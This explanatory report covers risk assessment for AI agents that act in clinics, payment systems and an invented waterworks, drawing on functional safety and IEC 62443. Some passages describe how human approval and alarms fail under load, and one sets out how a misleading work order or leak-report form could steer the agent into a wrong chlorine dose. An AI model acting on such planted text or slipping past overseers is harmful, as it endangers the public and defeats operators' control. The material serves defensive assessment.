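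Even when the agent can't avoid the approval step, people may accept its suggestions without checking them properly, a tendency called *automation bias*. This is difficult to detect from ordinary records. If 1 in 200 of the medication agent's renewals is wrong, a physician who approves them all without reading them will be right 99.5% of the time.

Approval deserves credit as a barrier only if the approver has enough time, the right information, the authority to refuse, and few enough requests.

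The more requests an agent sends, the less time reviewers have for each one. The clinic's physicians have time to read about 40 requests a day carefully. Suppose they catch 9 out of 10 wrong renewals when they do. If the agent sends 120 a day and they approve the other 80 unread, they catch only 3 out of 10 overall. They now miss wrong renewals seven times as often, although the approval procedure hasn't changed.

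Nagaraj and Lee included this effect in their simulation. Reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they examined, but their capacity was limited, so they examined a smaller share when many actions looked suspicious at once, as can happen during an attack or a widespread fault. Adding reviewers had diminishing returns. Each extra unit of review lowered the loss exceeded in 1% of sessions by $4,056 when capacity was near zero, but by only $589 near saturation. Like their other figures, these amounts are illustrative.

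The approver also needs information that the agent didn't have. In the stopped-drug case, a physician who reads the same outdated record as the agent will approve the renewal too, so the approval should get no credit for that scenario. It could get some if the screen also showed the hospital's latest discharge letter. HSE has a similar concern about plant operators, who both run the process and respond when it goes wrong. It says that demonstrating their independence is problematic, and its human factors specialists help judge whether a plant has achieved it.

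Authority means that the reviewer can block the action without justifying every delay to a manager who wants the queue cleared. If the reviewer can neither block nor reverse an action, Srivastava treats this as disproving the claim that oversight works.

To measure how well human approval works, Srivastava would insert known errors among the real requests, at a realistic workload, and count how many the reviewers catch. He would also record how often they reject correct actions, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. If the harm could be serious, the team that runs the agent can't rely solely on its own measurement. Srivastava acknowledges that such tests are costly and that people can game them. Reviewers may also become more careful once they know about the inserted errors, so the test could overstate how many errors they normally catch.

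Under the previous section's calculation for records with no failures, physicians would have to catch 29 inserted errors in a row to support a claim that they miss fewer than 1 in 10, and 299 in a row to support a claim of fewer than 1 in 100. At one inserted error per working day, the longer test would take more than a year. Few organisations could therefore justify assuming that human approval reduces harm much more than tenfold.

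A second approver doesn't necessarily reduce risk by another factor of ten, because both approvers may miss the same errors if they see the same screen or if the second assumes the first has checked. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a human also approve high-stakes ones. Approval by several agents works best if they don't share a model or data.

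### A race between spread and response

Alarms can limit the damage from a harmful action if someone responds soon enough, but they don't prevent the action itself. Suppose an attacker makes a refund agent send a wrong refund of $200 every ten seconds. An alarm sounds after 5 minutes, and staff stop the agent 25 minutes later. By then it has sent 180 refunds, worth $36,000. An alarm that sounded twice as fast would save only $3,000. A limit of one refund a minute would reduce the loss to $6,000 without anyone responding faster.

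Responding to a problem often takes longer than detecting it. OpenAI's training run of 20 September, for example, continued for hours after the alert. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Trading firms' kill switches serve a similar purpose, and dividing a network into separate parts can slow the spread of harm.

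Srivastava breaks the chance of containing a failure into three probabilities: that someone detects it, that they then intervene in time, and that the intervention contains it. If an alarm detects 90% of wrong actions, staff respond in time to half of those, and 90% of the timely responses work, staff contain about 40% of the wrong actions. About 60% of the harm therefore remains, rather than the 10% expected from the alarm's detection rate alone. This estimate assumes that the alarm detects harmful and harmless failures equally well. If it mostly catches the harmless ones, more harm gets through.

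At the waterworks, the operator has to close the valve before overdosed water reaches the first houses. Suppose the water takes 40 minutes to get there. During the day, the alarm takes 5 minutes, the operator needs 15 to confirm the reading, and closing the valve takes another 5, which leaves a margin of 15 minutes. If the night operator covers two sites and takes 40 minutes to arrive after the alarm, the water reaches the first houses before the valve can be closed. The assessor should therefore calculate the night shift separately or use the night timings for the whole estimate.

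The organisation can also give staff more time to respond. If the payment service holds every refund for a day before sending the money, staff have time to cancel all 180. Customers wait a day longer, but the company can easily reverse an action that would otherwise be hard to reverse.

### Why irreversible harm is different

An alarm is too late once people have drunk contaminated water or nobody can recover a payment. Nagaraj and Lee go further and claim to prove that no amount of detection or reversal is enough against irreversible harm, and that only prevention works. By prevention they mean making the action impossible, for example by withholding the permission it requires.

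The proof concerns an invented customer-service agent. A company accepts an average loss of no more than $2,500 in the worst 1% of sessions. Under the worst attack considered, about 0.59% of sessions contain an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000. These sessions make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss there must be at least 0.59 × $50,000, or nearly $30,000. In the simulation it was about $148,000, because many transfers were much larger than $50,000. More review or better recovery would reduce other losses, but not the losses from these transfers. The company can calculate this before it builds any safeguards.

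The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. The conclusion then follows almost immediately, because only prevention can affect these transfers in the model. The assumption is reasonable if the reviewer reads the logs afterwards, but wrong if the reviewer has to release each transfer before the money moves. Nagaraj and Lee accept this limitation and describe their conclusion as a claim about how a system's controls are arranged, "to be defended per system, not a universal law."

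Review can partly replace prevention. If reviewers block a share q of the irreversible actions, the minimum loss falls to 1 − q times its earlier value. To reduce the simulated loss from $148,000 to $2,500, they would have to block more than 98% of the irreversible transfers. The inserted-error tests suggest that it would be difficult to demonstrate such a high block rate.

In Nagaraj and Lee's first simulation, where reviewers block 90% of what they examine, review could stop irreversible transfers. Even with as much review as possible, about 6.6 sessions in 10,000 ended in one. That rate might be tolerable for a company with a few hundred sessions a year, but at a million sessions a year it means about 660 irreversible losses.

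The result therefore supports preferring prevention where an agent acts often and a single mistake could be very harmful, but it doesn't show that only prevention works. Prevention doesn't rely on anyone noticing a problem or acting in time, but it can still fail. Someone may grant a permission by mistake, and the mechanical stop at the waterworks fails 1 time in 100.

An organisation can keep irreversible actions available without giving them to the agent. Nagaraj and Lee suggest moving such actions to a separate process with its own authorisation. The clinic could, for example, remove from the agent's list every drug that could kill a patient if renewed wrongly, and have physicians handle those requests from the start. This would add to the physicians' workload, and the requests would count towards the 40 a day that they have time to read.

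## How is physical harm estimated in an industrial plant?

The waterworks example showed how to estimate how often an overdose of chlorine would reach the town, but not how many people would fall ill. Engineers estimate that with *consequence analysis*, in which they trace the effects of a wrong command through the plant to any injuries, interruptions to service or damage to equipment.

### From a wrong command to an injury

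A wrong command first causes a *process deviation*, in which a pressure, temperature, flow or concentration leaves its intended range. If the deviation goes far enough, a pipe bursts, a machine breaks or a dangerous substance escapes. The harm depends on who is nearby, how long they are exposed and how long repairs take.

A process simulation covers the first part of this chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the waterworks agent raises the chlorine dose from 1 to 20 milligrams per litre. The water then passes through a well-mixed tank that holds two hours' flow. If none of the chlorine reacts on the way, the concentration leaving the tank after t hours is:

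20 − 19e^(−t/2) milligrams per litre

The water passes 4 milligrams, the US limit for the yearly average, after about 21 minutes and reaches 13 after two hours. A short time above 4 milligrams won't necessarily make anyone ill, but the limit is a useful point at which to require a response. If the agent had ordered 5 milligrams instead of 20, the water would have taken about 2 hours and 46 minutes to pass the limit. The simulation therefore shows how bad a deviation could become and how long staff have to stop it.

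Some damage takes only seconds. When a valve shuts suddenly, it stops the moving water behind it and sends a pressure surge back along the pipe. In a steel pipe, stopping water that flows at one metre per second adds roughly 10 bar, which may be enough to burst an old pipe. Limiting the valve's speed would prevent this, but limiting its position wouldn't, because "closed" is a normal position. Assessors should therefore simulate fast and unusual sequences of commands as well as extreme values.

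If a dangerous substance escapes, engineers need further models. Suppose the plant stores chlorine as a liquid under pressure, and the agent opens a valve while a technician has the pipe disconnected. One model calculates how fast the chlorine escapes from the pressure and the size of the opening. A *dispersion model* then calculates the concentration downwind, accounting for chlorine gas being heavier than air and staying near the ground. A third model converts the concentration C and the exposure time t into a probability of injury, often using a *toxic load*, C^n × t. If n is 2, doubling the concentration does as much harm as quadrupling the exposure time.

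The result also depends on circumstances unrelated to the agent. Suppose gas detectors close a second valve in 9 releases out of 10, so that only the technician is hurt. In the remaining release, the gas injures 40 people if the wind blows towards nearby houses, which it does a fifth of the time, and two people otherwise. The average is 1.86 injuries per release. Wind blows the gas towards the houses in only 2% of releases, but these cause 43% of the injuries, so the assessor needs weather records and a map of the houses as well as test results for the agent.

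The frequency of the release must be estimated just as carefully. If the agent opens the valve by mistake once in ten years and the pipe is disconnected 1% of the time, multiplying the two gives one release in 1,000 years. But the agent may make more mistakes during maintenance, when sensor readings look strange. If half of its mistakes happen while the pipe is disconnected, the expected frequency is one release in 20 years.

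### Starting from the worst outcome

In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, wrecked a large diesel generator by sending remote commands that opened and closed its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. The breakers operated exactly as commanded. The laboratory later developed *consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering* (CCE), a method for protecting plants from sabotage. It starts with the worst outcomes and works back to the commands that could cause them.

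Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE) has four phases. The team first lists the events that would do unacceptable damage and scores them by criteria such as public safety, the area affected, how long the disruption lasts and the cost of recovery. At a waterworks, the list might include poisoned water, a chlorine cloud and a week without supply. Next, the team maps everything each event depends on, including controllers, suppliers, staff and documents. It then works out how an attacker could cause each event, and what access and knowledge they would need. In the last phase, engineers try to make each event impossible or less severe, perhaps by fitting a valve that physically can't close fast or by keeping less chlorine on site. They also look for ways to detect attacks that remain possible.

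The method also suits AI agents, although its developers had human attackers in mind. The team looks for the worst sequence of commands that the agent's permissions allow, rather than what the agent is likely to do. If the agent can stop every pump and empty the storage tank, the town could be without water until the tank is refilled, whether the cause is an intruder, a misread instruction or a software fault.

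CCE assumes a capable attacker and ignores how likely the attack is. This helps when nobody can estimate how often an agent will misbehave, but it means CCE can't be used to calculate expected harm. It also isn't meant to find small losses that happen every day. A plant could use CCE to decide which actions the agent must never be able to take, and ordinary consequence analysis for the remaining actions.

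### Safety functions and their reliability

*Functional safety* is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that must work correctly to prevent an accident. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants such as refineries. Both are built around the *safety function*, which brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular dangerous event threatens. An example is the hardwired trip that stops the chlorine pump when the flow is too high.

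The safe state isn't always obvious. If the trip stops the chlorine pump but water keeps flowing, the town eventually receives undisinfected water. If the trip also stops the water, homes and hospitals lose their supply once the storage tanks run dry. The assessor has to estimate the harm from the safe state too, particularly if the agent might trigger it often.

A *safety integrity level* (SIL) is a rating of how reliably a safety function must work. There are four levels, and IEC 61511 discourages designs that need the highest.

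| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

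The second and third columns apply when the plant needs the function no more than once a year. If the plant needs it more often, engineers use the last column.

Plants give safety functions their own sensors, logic and valves, separate from ordinary control, because these functions must protect against hazards that include faults in the control system itself. If the two systems shared parts, a single fault could disable both, which is called a common-cause failure.

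An agent can change the SIL that a plant needs without altering the safety function. Suppose a conventional controller would order a dangerous overdose once in ten years, and the plant accepts one overdose reaching the town in 10,000 years. The mechanical stop on the pump fails 1 time in 100, so the safety function, a trip, may fail at most 1 time in 10, which any SIL 1 function achieves. If an agent replaces the controller and orders an overdose once a year, the trip may fail at most 1 time in 100. The plant then needs a SIL 2 trip or another barrier that reduces the risk tenfold.

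### How much credit can an agent earn?

IEC 61511 limits how much engineers may rely on an ordinary control system that does not meet the standard. They may credit it with reducing the risk of an accident by a factor of no more than 10. When they consider its failures as a possible cause of accidents, they must assume a rate of at least one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years.

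The limits were not written for AI agents, but it would be hard to justify trusting a language model more than a conventional controller whose program engineers can inspect. Assessors should therefore treat the limits as the best values an agent can get, and assume worse ones if the plant can't show that its agent meets them.

An assessor could not assume that the waterworks agent would issue fewer than one dangerous command in 11 years, however good its test record. Testing alone could hardly support a lower rate, because that would take more than 34 years of operation without a dangerous command.

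If an agent watches for mistakes made by others, its warnings could reduce the risk at most tenfold. The estimate should not count them as protection against accidents that the agent itself starts. If the agent and the control system depend on the same sensors or network, the estimate should count only the control system's own tenfold reduction.

### What the functional safety standards say about AI

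Until recently, functional safety standards barely mentioned AI. The main document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It notes that established standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. One difficulty is that engineers normally check software against a specification, while a machine-learning system's behaviour comes largely from data.

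The report gives an example of classifying AI by its use and by how well engineers can assess it. At usage level A, the AI is part of a safety-related system. At level B, engineers used the AI only to develop such a system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the plant needs that function. At level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function because engineers have separated the two enough.

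The other scale sorts technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough to develop and review Class I technology. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, deep-learning models are more likely to fall in Class II or III. A large language model that chooses its own next step would probably belong in Class III.

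The waterworks agent is at level C as long as it only sets the dose, because each dangerous dose requires the trip to act. If it can also change the trip's setting, it is hard to argue that it is outside the safety function. The classification has no recognised method for Class III technology at levels A to C. The existing standards suffice for all three classes only at level D, which an agent that controls the dose can't easily reach.

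This doesn't rule out every agent. The report also covers conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. A plant could treat the agent as part of the equipment that might fail, assume a pessimistic rate of dangerous commands, and design a conventional trip to handle that rate. The safety argument would then depend on the trip rather than on proof that the language model is reliable.

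ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this groundwork into requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from Germany's standards body, Part 1 will cover AI inside safety functions, AI used to develop them, and conventional safety functions that protect systems using AI. Part 2 will contain guidance and Part 3 examples. Voting and comments on a committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026, the latest step for that part in the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In a May talk at the US standards institute NIST, Rudy Belliardi, secretary of the IEC committee for industrial automation, listed all three parts as unfinished. These records give no publication date for any part, so as of December 2026 plants have no published TS 22440 to comply with.

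In the talk *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, Belliardi (2026) also explains why, in his personal view, agents are difficult to fit into these standards. They can change roles, their incidents may not be reproducible, and their probabilistic behaviour makes the risk hard to quantify. He considers cyber security standards for AI-heavy factories more urgent than functional safety standards, and further behind. His committee has also begun a series on industrial agents, IEC 63718. Until such standards exist, he says, AI in manufacturing has to meet the current ones.

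### The December 2025 guidance for plants

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives more practical advice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from five other countries, including Germany and the Netherlands. It groups uses of AI according to the *Purdue model*, which divides a plant's computers into levels, from the sensors and valves up to the business network.

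| Purdue level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Providing data to train predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
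| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and analysis of plant data |

According to the guidance, plants typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. The waterworks agent would differ from this pattern because its language model would send commands to local controllers. The table describes established and potential uses and does not forbid others, but none of its examples resembles this agent.

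The guidance is much firmer on safety decisions. Its section on AI risks warns that AI may be unreliable and may invent plausible but false data. It concludes that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments." "Safety" here means functional safety, so the sentence clearly covers the decision to trip the chlorine pump, but probably not the choice of a pump speed to save electricity. It is less clear whether it covers setting the normal chlorine dose, which is an ordinary control setting but can poison people if it is wrong.

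For active control, CISA and its partners advise plants to limit what AI does without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them and AI may respond too slowly for the process. They recommend testing on dedicated equipment, then on more realistic systems that include hardware in the loop, and only then in production. They also recommend setting thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people.

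That fallback also needs testing. The guidance warns that operators who rarely run the plant by hand may lose the skill, and the change of control can disturb the process. If the agent has gradually altered twenty settings, a conventional controller still set to last month's values might change them all back at once. An assessor should count the fallback as a barrier only if staff have practised it under realistic conditions, including at night.

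The guidance doesn't state how low the probability of harm must be, or how much an operator's approval reduces risk. Those numbers have to come from the plant's own analysis and the functional safety standards. *Standardizing AI Risk Assessments for Critical Infrastructure*, a blog post from the American National Standards Institute, notes that no single standard yet covers all of AI risk assessment in operational technology.

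### Experiments with agents that control a process

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), two engineers at Imperial College London, tested how well language models can plan a recovery from a fault and control a physical process. They first gave models random maps of 4 to 25 possible plant states and asked for a permitted route from a faulty state to normal operation. A checking step rejected invalid routes, and the model could try again up to five times.

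With retries, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini found a valid route on every map. Without retries, GPT-4o succeeded on 80% to 100% of the maps, depending on their size. A small open-source model, LLaMA 3.2, found valid routes on only 30% of the largest maps even with retries, often because it repeated a route the checker had already rejected. Despite the perfect scores, the true failure rate could still exceed 1%, because the test covered only about 200 maps. The maps also contained no physics, and a conventional search program would solve them without errors.

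In the second experiment, the models had to keep the average temperature of two small heaters steady while a fan cooled one of them. The baseline was PID control, the standard formula most plants use to correct a measured error. The table shows the time-weighted average temperature error in degrees.

| Controller | Real heaters | Simulated heaters |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
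| GPT-4o | not reported | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not reported | 1.29 |
| LLaMA (two versions) | not reported | 1.88 and 2.12 |

Even the best language model's error was 35% larger than PID control's on the real heaters and about three times as large in the simulation, although Vyas and Mercangöz describe the performance as similar. On the real equipment, a decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73 seconds, while the heaters kept running on the previous command. In the simulation, the engineers paused the process while the model produced its answer, which no chemical plant could do.

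On the real heaters, the checker sent commands from GPT-3.5 back 20 times because their power was outside the allowed range. It never did so with the GPT models in the simulation. These figures are the closest thing to a count of violations. Other commands were within limits but relied on incorrect physics. One model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter, and another ignored heat losses. In one comparison, a model's forecast was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds.

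These models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. The results still show why a checker outside the model matters, and why it has to test a command's effect as well as its size. The error rates can't be applied to a waterworks, because the equipment was a slow laboratory kit with a single target temperature. The two engineers suggest that agents start as advisers on non-critical matters before anyone trusts them with direct control.

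Krans and Idzikowski (2026) write in *Agentic AI in OT* that most industrial agents still only monitor equipment and notify people. They work for an automation company and name no plant, so this is an informed impression, not a survey. The best-known case of direct control by AI used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, rather than a language model. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that this system had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. This shows that AI can control a real process for weeks, but it provides little evidence about agents that interpret written instructions and choose among many tools.

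### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Even without AI, experts can disagree widely about the risk of the same plant. Around 2000, seven teams analysed one ammonia storage facility for a European project called ASSURANCE. Denmark's Risø National Laboratory and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared the results to find out why they differed.

The teams gave very different estimates of how often the same accidents would happen and how severe the consequences would be, partly because they used different assumptions, data and calculation methods. Teams that ranked accidents by both probability and consequences could also reach completely different conclusions from teams that considered only consequences. But the teams that used probabilities produced similar rankings, even though their frequency estimates differed.

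A ranking of dangers is enough to decide which to reduce first, but not whether a plant is safe enough. Suppose two teams both rank a serious release as the plant's worst accident, but one expects it once in 1,000 years and the other once in 10,000. If the owner accepts no more than one in 5,000 years, the plant could operate under the second team's estimate but not the first's.

An agent adds another uncertain number at the start of this chain, the rate at which it issues dangerous commands. There is far less experience with this rate than with the rates for leaking valves or broken pipes. A plant that wants to rely on such an estimate should have a second team repeat the critical parts independently. If one result is within the limit and the other is not, the owner would do better to reduce the chlorine on site or add a conventional trip until both estimates are acceptable than to average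 them, which would hide the disagreement.

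## What does IEC 62443 cover, and what does it leave out?

Anyone who takes over an agent with write access to a plant can do whatever the agent is allowed to do. The main standard for protecting plants against intruders is IEC 62443, a series that the International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop together. It covers the security of industrial control systems against attack and misuse. It isn't a functional safety standard, so it doesn't specify how reliably an automatic shutdown must stop a pump. IEC notes that the energy sector has also adopted the series, and a standard for health software derives from it.

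### Who uses which part

The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series* (2020) divides responsibility among four roles. The *asset owner* operates the plant and is accountable for its cyber security risk. A *product supplier* makes the controllers and software, an *integration service provider* designs and installs the system, and a *maintenance service provider* looks after it. One organisation can have several of these roles.

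Each part of the series has its own main users. Part 1-1 defines the terms for everyone. Asset owners use Part 2-1 to set up a security programme, and Part 2-4 sets requirements for the firms that install and maintain systems. Part 3-2 describes the risk assessment, which owners and integrators usually do together. Part 3-3 lists technical requirements for a whole control system, and Part 4-2 lists them for single components such as controllers. Suppliers use Part 4-1 to develop products securely.

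### The risk assessment in Part 3-2

Part 3-2 of IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020) covers the steps from defining a system to documenting its security requirements. The team first defines the *system under consideration*, including its perimeter and every access point. It then makes an initial assessment of the worst risk, before counting any safeguards.

Next, the team divides the system into zones and conduits. *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443*, a guide from the industrial security company Dragos, defines a *zone* as a group of systems and components with common security requirements. A *conduit* is a group of communication channels that connects zones. The controllers for the chlorine pumps might form one zone and the office computers another, with a conduit between them for daily reports.

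If the initial risk is higher than the owner tolerates, the team assesses each zone and conduit in detail. It identifies the threats and weaknesses, estimates the consequences and likelihood of an attack, and checks whether existing safeguards are enough. It also sets a *target security level* (SL-T) for each zone and conduit. The team then documents the requirements and assumptions, and the asset owner approves them. Dragos notes that the series doesn't prescribe an exact method for estimating risk and recommends one that fits the organisation's other risk processes. A waterworks could therefore reuse the consequence estimates from its safety analysis.

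### Security levels and foundational requirements

The four security levels describe the attacker that a zone must resist.

| Level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | General | Low |
| 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
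| 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* gives an isolated hacker as an example for level 2, a group of hacktivists or terrorists for level 3, and a nation state for level 4. Level 0 applies to zones with no particular requirements.

The SL-T is the level the owner wants. The *capability* level is what a product can provide when configured properly, and the *achieved* level is what the owner measures in the working plant. If a controller is capable of level 3 but still has its factory password, the zone's achieved level may be much lower. If an old controller has no password, the owner can compensate with another measure, such as a locked room.

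The technical requirements fall under seven *foundational requirements*:

| Foundational requirement | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | Establish who or what is asking for access |
| Use control | Limit each user to the actions that its permissions cover |
| System integrity | Prevent unauthorised changes to software, data and messages |
| Data confidentiality | Keep sensitive data from anyone not entitled to it |
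| Restricted data flow | Divide the network and control what passes between its parts |
| Timely response to events | Record events and help staff to detect and respond to violations |
| Resource availability | Keep essential functions running under overload or attack, and restore them afterwards |

A zone can have a different level for each of these. The dosing zone might need level 3 for use control but only level 1 for confidentiality, because the chlorine dose doesn't need to be kept secret.

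Security levels are easy to confuse with safety integrity levels (SILs) because both scales run from 1 to 4. A SIL corresponds to a range of failure probabilities, whereas Dragos describes the security levels as qualitative. An engineer therefore can't convert security level 3 into a probability and multiply it by the failure probabilities of other barriers. The probability of a successful attack would also be hard to estimate. Records from many similar valves show roughly how often a valve sticks, but attackers search for weak points, and a newly published flaw can make thousands of identical controllers vulnerable on the same day. The same equipment can also rate very differently on the two scales. For example, a SIL 3 trip with an unprotected network connection might not even stop someone from interfering with it by accident.

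### The waterworks agent under Part 3-2

In this invented example, a server at the waterworks runs the agent's software and stores its credentials. The language model runs on a supplier's computers. The system under consideration has to include the server and the supplier's computers, because a command to the chlorine pump depends on both.

The agent should have its own zone. It needs a link to the model supplier, and the dosing controllers don't, so the two have different security requirements. If the agent shared the controllers' zone, its internet connection would lead straight into that zone. The hardwired trip also belongs in a separate zone, with no conduit from the agent, so that the agent can't change the trip's setting.

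| What the agent does | Conduit it uses | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reads sensors and alarms | From the supervision zone | Learn the state of the plant |
| Reads work orders | From the business network | Plant false information |
| Asks the model for the next step | To and from the supplier's cloud | Replace the model's answer |
| Sets the dose and pump speeds | To the dosing zone | Make the water unsafe or cut off the supply |

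Without the write access in the last row, an intruder who took over the agent could steal plant data or mislead the operators with a false summary, and the owner might set the target security level (SL-T) for the agent's zone at 2. With write access, the intruder could at worst poison the water. They could reach the pump from the agent's zone without another break-in, so weaker protection there would let them bypass the dosing zone's defences. If the dosing zone needs level 3, so do the agent's zone and the conduit between them. The owner may be able to justify a lower level if a mechanical stop keeps every possible dose harmless, but the pump speeds would still need their own analysis.

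The choice of level also depends on what attackers can do. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can sometimes turn network access to an industrial controller into lasting effects on a simulated process. Owners should therefore review how much skill they assume such an attack takes.

Several requirements in Part 3-3, *Industrial communication networks* (IEC, 2013), are directly relevant to the agent. The first is to identify software and devices as well as people, starting at level 2, and to identify each of them uniquely, starting at level 3. The agent should therefore have its own account. If it used the night operator's, nobody could tell from the logs which of them had changed the dose.

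The requirements for permissions also become stricter with the level. From level 2, the system must enforce permissions for all users. *Fulfillment of the requirements (FR2)*, from the industrial drive manufacturer SEW-Eurodrive, describes these users as people, software processes and devices. Level 3 adds a way for a supervisor to override permissions. Only level 4 requires dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the process. A waterworks that wants a person to approve each change in the chlorine dose would have to add this safeguard itself, because an SL-T of 3 doesn't require it. *Least privilege*, which means giving each user only the access its task needs, applies at every level.

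The data flow requirements cover dividing the network into zones and protecting the boundaries between them. At the waterworks, the conduit to the dosing zone should carry only the agent's commands for the dose and pump speeds. Part 3-3 also restricts general person-to-person messages, such as email, in control systems. An agent can undermine this restriction without breaking it by reading a message on the business network and changing the dose in response. The message then affects the pump without ever entering the dosing zone.

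Finally, Part 3-3 requires the system to record events with timestamps, protect the records and make them accessible. These logs would record that the agent set the dose to 5 milligrams per litre at 3:10 a.m. They wouldn't necessarily include what the agent had read beforehand or which version of the model was running, and investigators would need both to find the cause.

### When an approved command is wrong

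Suppose a contractor is about to disinfect a new water main that isn't yet connected to any homes. She writes "raise chlorine to 5 during the flush" in a work order. The agent reads it, assumes it refers to the town's supply, and sends the command. The permitted range goes up to 5 because the plant sometimes needs a high dose after contamination.

The system confirms that the command came from the agent and that the agent has permission to set this dose. The conduit lets the command through because it has the expected form, and the log records it correctly. The town gets the wrong dose even though all the security measures work as intended.

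The security levels don't help much in assessing the harm an agent could cause, because they are based on the means, resources, skills and motivation of someone who violates the rules. The agent has valid credentials, knows a lot about industrial control and can act every minute, but it has no motive and isn't violating a rule. Raising the target security level (SL-T) from 2 to 4 would make it harder for an intruder to take over the agent, but it wouldn't make the agent less likely to misread a work order.

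If an outsider wrote the misleading work order on purpose, there is an attacker, and Part 3-2 clearly applies. But the attacker wouldn't have to break into the dosing zone or know anything about its controllers. Filling in a web form for reporting leaks might be enough, if the agent reads the reports. Level 2 describes attacks by simple means like this, but the owner may have expected such a consequence only from a much more capable attacker. The assessment should therefore treat every source of text the agent reads as a possible way in.

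### How much the series already covers

A reasonable objection is that level 1 already includes mistakes. Schneider Electric lists the motivation for level 1 as "mistakes", and PLCnext, a platform for industrial controllers, gives the example of an operator or maintenance worker who carelessly disregards the rules. InstMC's *Cyber security in industry an overview of IEC 62443 ISA99*, from a British institute for measurement and control, also says that systems must be secure against accidental events as well as malicious acts.

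The objection is partly right. If the agent tries to open a valve it has no permission to use, use control will stop it. According to SEW-Eurodrive's *Meaning of the security levels*, level 1 for resource availability includes overloads caused by "accidental actions of an entity", so it also covers an agent that gets stuck in a loop and sends a controller thousands of requests a minute. Both are realistic errors for an agent, and a plant that follows the series should already have safeguards against them.

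For use control, SEW-Eurodrive's *Meaning of the security level* describes level 1 as restricting use "according to defined permissions". A wrong dose within the permitted range doesn't exceed any permission. An operator who misreads the work order can enter such a dose too, so this limit of the IEC 62443 series is older than AI. Plants manage operators' mistakes in other ways, including training and functional safety. An agent doesn't benefit from the training, and it may make far more decisions in a shift than an operator would.

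The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) recommends security level 2 as the minimum, because level 1 is designed to protect only against casual or coincidental access and misuse. Level 2 is a good minimum for an agent too, because the requirements on software's identity and permissions begin there, but meeting them wouldn't improve the agent's decisions.

A plant can apply least privilege to values as well as equipment. The owner could limit the agent to doses between 0.5 and 2 milligrams and require an operator to set anything higher, which would have stopped the command in the example. Part 3-3 also requires input validation, which can reject values that are malformed or out of range. But half a milligram is within the range, and although it may be plenty for clean groundwater, it may be far too little after a storm has washed sewage into the river.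 A rule that accounts for the water's condition would be better, but the series doesn't contain rules about chlorine, so someone has to derive one from a hazard analysis.

Another requirement, deterministic output, puts equipment into a predetermined state when normal operation fails. This helps if the agent crashes, but not if it sends a wrong dose, because the system still appears to be operating normally and the predetermined state is not triggered.

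In *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* (Labs), Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, says that anyone who follows the series "should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that zones and conduits block all communication the owner hasn't explicitly allowed, so AI inside a product can't contact anything outside its zone. His argument holds up well for the risk of AI leaking plant data or being installed by staff without permission. It doesn't apply to the waterworks agent's mistakes, because the agent needs an approved conduit to the pump to do its job.

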